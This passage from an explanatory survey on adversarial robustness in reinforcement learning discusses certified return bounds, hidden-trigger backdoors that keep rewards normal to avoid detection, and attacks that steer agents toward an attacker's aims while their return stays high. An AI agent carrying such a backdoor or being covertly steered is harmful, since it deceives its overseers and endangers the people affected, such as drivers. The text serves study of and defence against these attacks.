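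Neither study included an agent trained with reward-preserving attacks. Schott and colleagues tested such agents themselves, but their tests can't show how one would have fared against these attackers. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues let the attacker change each of 17 readings by up to 0.15, which allows a straight-line distance of 0.15 × √17, or about 0.62. Schott and colleagues tested magnitudes up to 0.2. If both use the same scale for the readings, the 2026 attackers could make changes about three times as large, and they were also better at choosing which changes to make. The missing experiment would be straightforward but would take a lot of computing, because a full set of 2,328 attackers takes about 1,400 processor-hours per defence and robot.

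### Guaranteed minimum returns

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given size can push an agent's expected return below a stated number. The true worst-case return lies between that number and the lowest expected return that known attacks of that size have caused.

Most certificates of this kind rely on adding random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every reading before the agent uses it. An attacker who shifts a reading by much less than σ barely changes the range of noisy readings the agent is likely to see, so the agent's behaviour can't change much either. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to bound total reward directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extended it to measures that also penalise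 variable returns.

Their attacker has a budget ε for the whole episode. If the sizes of all its changes to all readings may add up to at most ε, it can alter the probability of any outcome by at most

2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In their Lunar Lander test, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad and σ is 0.05. Suppose the noisy policy lands safely 95 per cent of the time. The formula then guarantees the following:

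| Budget for the episode | Largest change in probability | Guaranteed chance of landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 95% | none |

These budgets are small. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 steps allows a total change of only 0.001 per step. Li and colleagues also certify budgets measured by straight-line distance over the whole episode, the largest just under 1. By that measure, Andam and colleagues' attackers could use about 20 on HalfCheetah, where they could change 17 readings by 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps. The tasks and scales differ, but a certificate for a budget under 1 gives little assurance against attacks that use about 20.

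More noise makes the guarantee hold against larger perturbations, because the formula depends on ε/σ, but it also makes the agent worse at its task. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports that certified returns drop rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows, and that they are far below what the same agent earns without noise. Li and colleagues didn't attack their agents, so it is hard to say how much of this is real weakness and how much comes from a bound that lies below the true worst case.

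The certificate holds with 99 per cent confidence, because Li and colleagues estimate the agent's ordinary performance from a sample of episodes. Their derivation also assumes that the attacker changes only the first reading, on the grounds that this affects everything afterwards. That derivation alone would not cover an attacker who waits until the robot is on the bridge. But according to Li and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who spreads a budget over the episode can do no more damage than some attacker who uses it all at the start. The certificate can therefore probably be extended to attackers who wait, at least for straight-line budgets.

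Li and colleagues also found that moderately cautious training raised the certified return. In one test, the agent decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. A cautious agent repairs it earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make the agent skip a needed repair. An overly cautious agent repairs the machine far too often, and the certified return falls again.

A certificate applies to the finished agent, however it was trained. An engineer could therefore add noise to an agent trained with reward-preserving attacks and certify the result. That would restore a worst-case guarantee, but only for small perturbations. Schott and colleagues haven't tried this approach.

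### Attackers who leave the return alone

Some attackers preserve return because an agent that failed at its task would attract attention. In a hidden-trigger attack, also called a backdoor, the attacker tampers with training so that the agent behaves normally until it observes a particular signal, and then does what the attacker wants.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that keeps rewards within the environment's normal range. Earlier attacks of this type relied on rewards far outside that range and failed when the trainer enforced it. The new attack had a success rate of 100 per cent in several environments, with minimal effect on the agent's task performance.

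A preservation fraction does not help here, because the agent earns its usual return as long as the trigger is absent. The tampering would look acceptable even at α = 1. Testing with learned attackers may not reveal it either, since the trigger may lie outside the perturbations the test allows.

Other attackers want the agent to behave in a particular way, regardless of the return it earns. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) give the examples of making a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, or drive past a particular shop. They show that an attack with very limited access to the victim can steer it about as well as existing attacks that need full access.

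Suppose a delivery robot gets a return of 0.90 on its usual street and 0.88 on a street that passes the attacker's shop, and the worst attack would reduce its return to zero. At α = 0.95, the attacker must leave the robot a return of at least 0.855, so it can send the robot past the shop. A test that measures only return would record a loss of about 2 per cent. Training wouldn't prepare the agent for this attack either, because the training adversary searches for the perturbation that reduces return the most.

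Yamabe and colleagues argue that regret-based training and certified returns miss the same kind of harm because both measure harm by the victim's reward. *RAT*, a method for attacks of this kind, is motivated by a similar criticism, that reward is usually too general to express complex safety requirements. A designer could add a penalty for each unwanted behaviour, but would have to guess what the attacker wants. The attack may also harm people whose interests are not part of the reward, such as the other drivers stuck at the crossing.

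Yamabe and colleagues propose a defence that does not assume a particular aim for the attacker. It trains the agent to react less to small changes in its readings, and this training is strongest for the early part of an episode because an early wrong action affects everything that follows. Compared with training equally strongly for the whole episode, this improved performance on the original task by 28.2 per cent with similar robustness.

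Reward-preserving training might give some of the same protection by accident. Schott and colleagues expect agents that train under observation attacks to become less sensitive to isolated perturbations, and such agents should be harder to steer for any purpose. They haven't tested this, and they also warn that a reward-preserving attack can make conditions seem normal to an agent under attack, which someone could exploit for deception.
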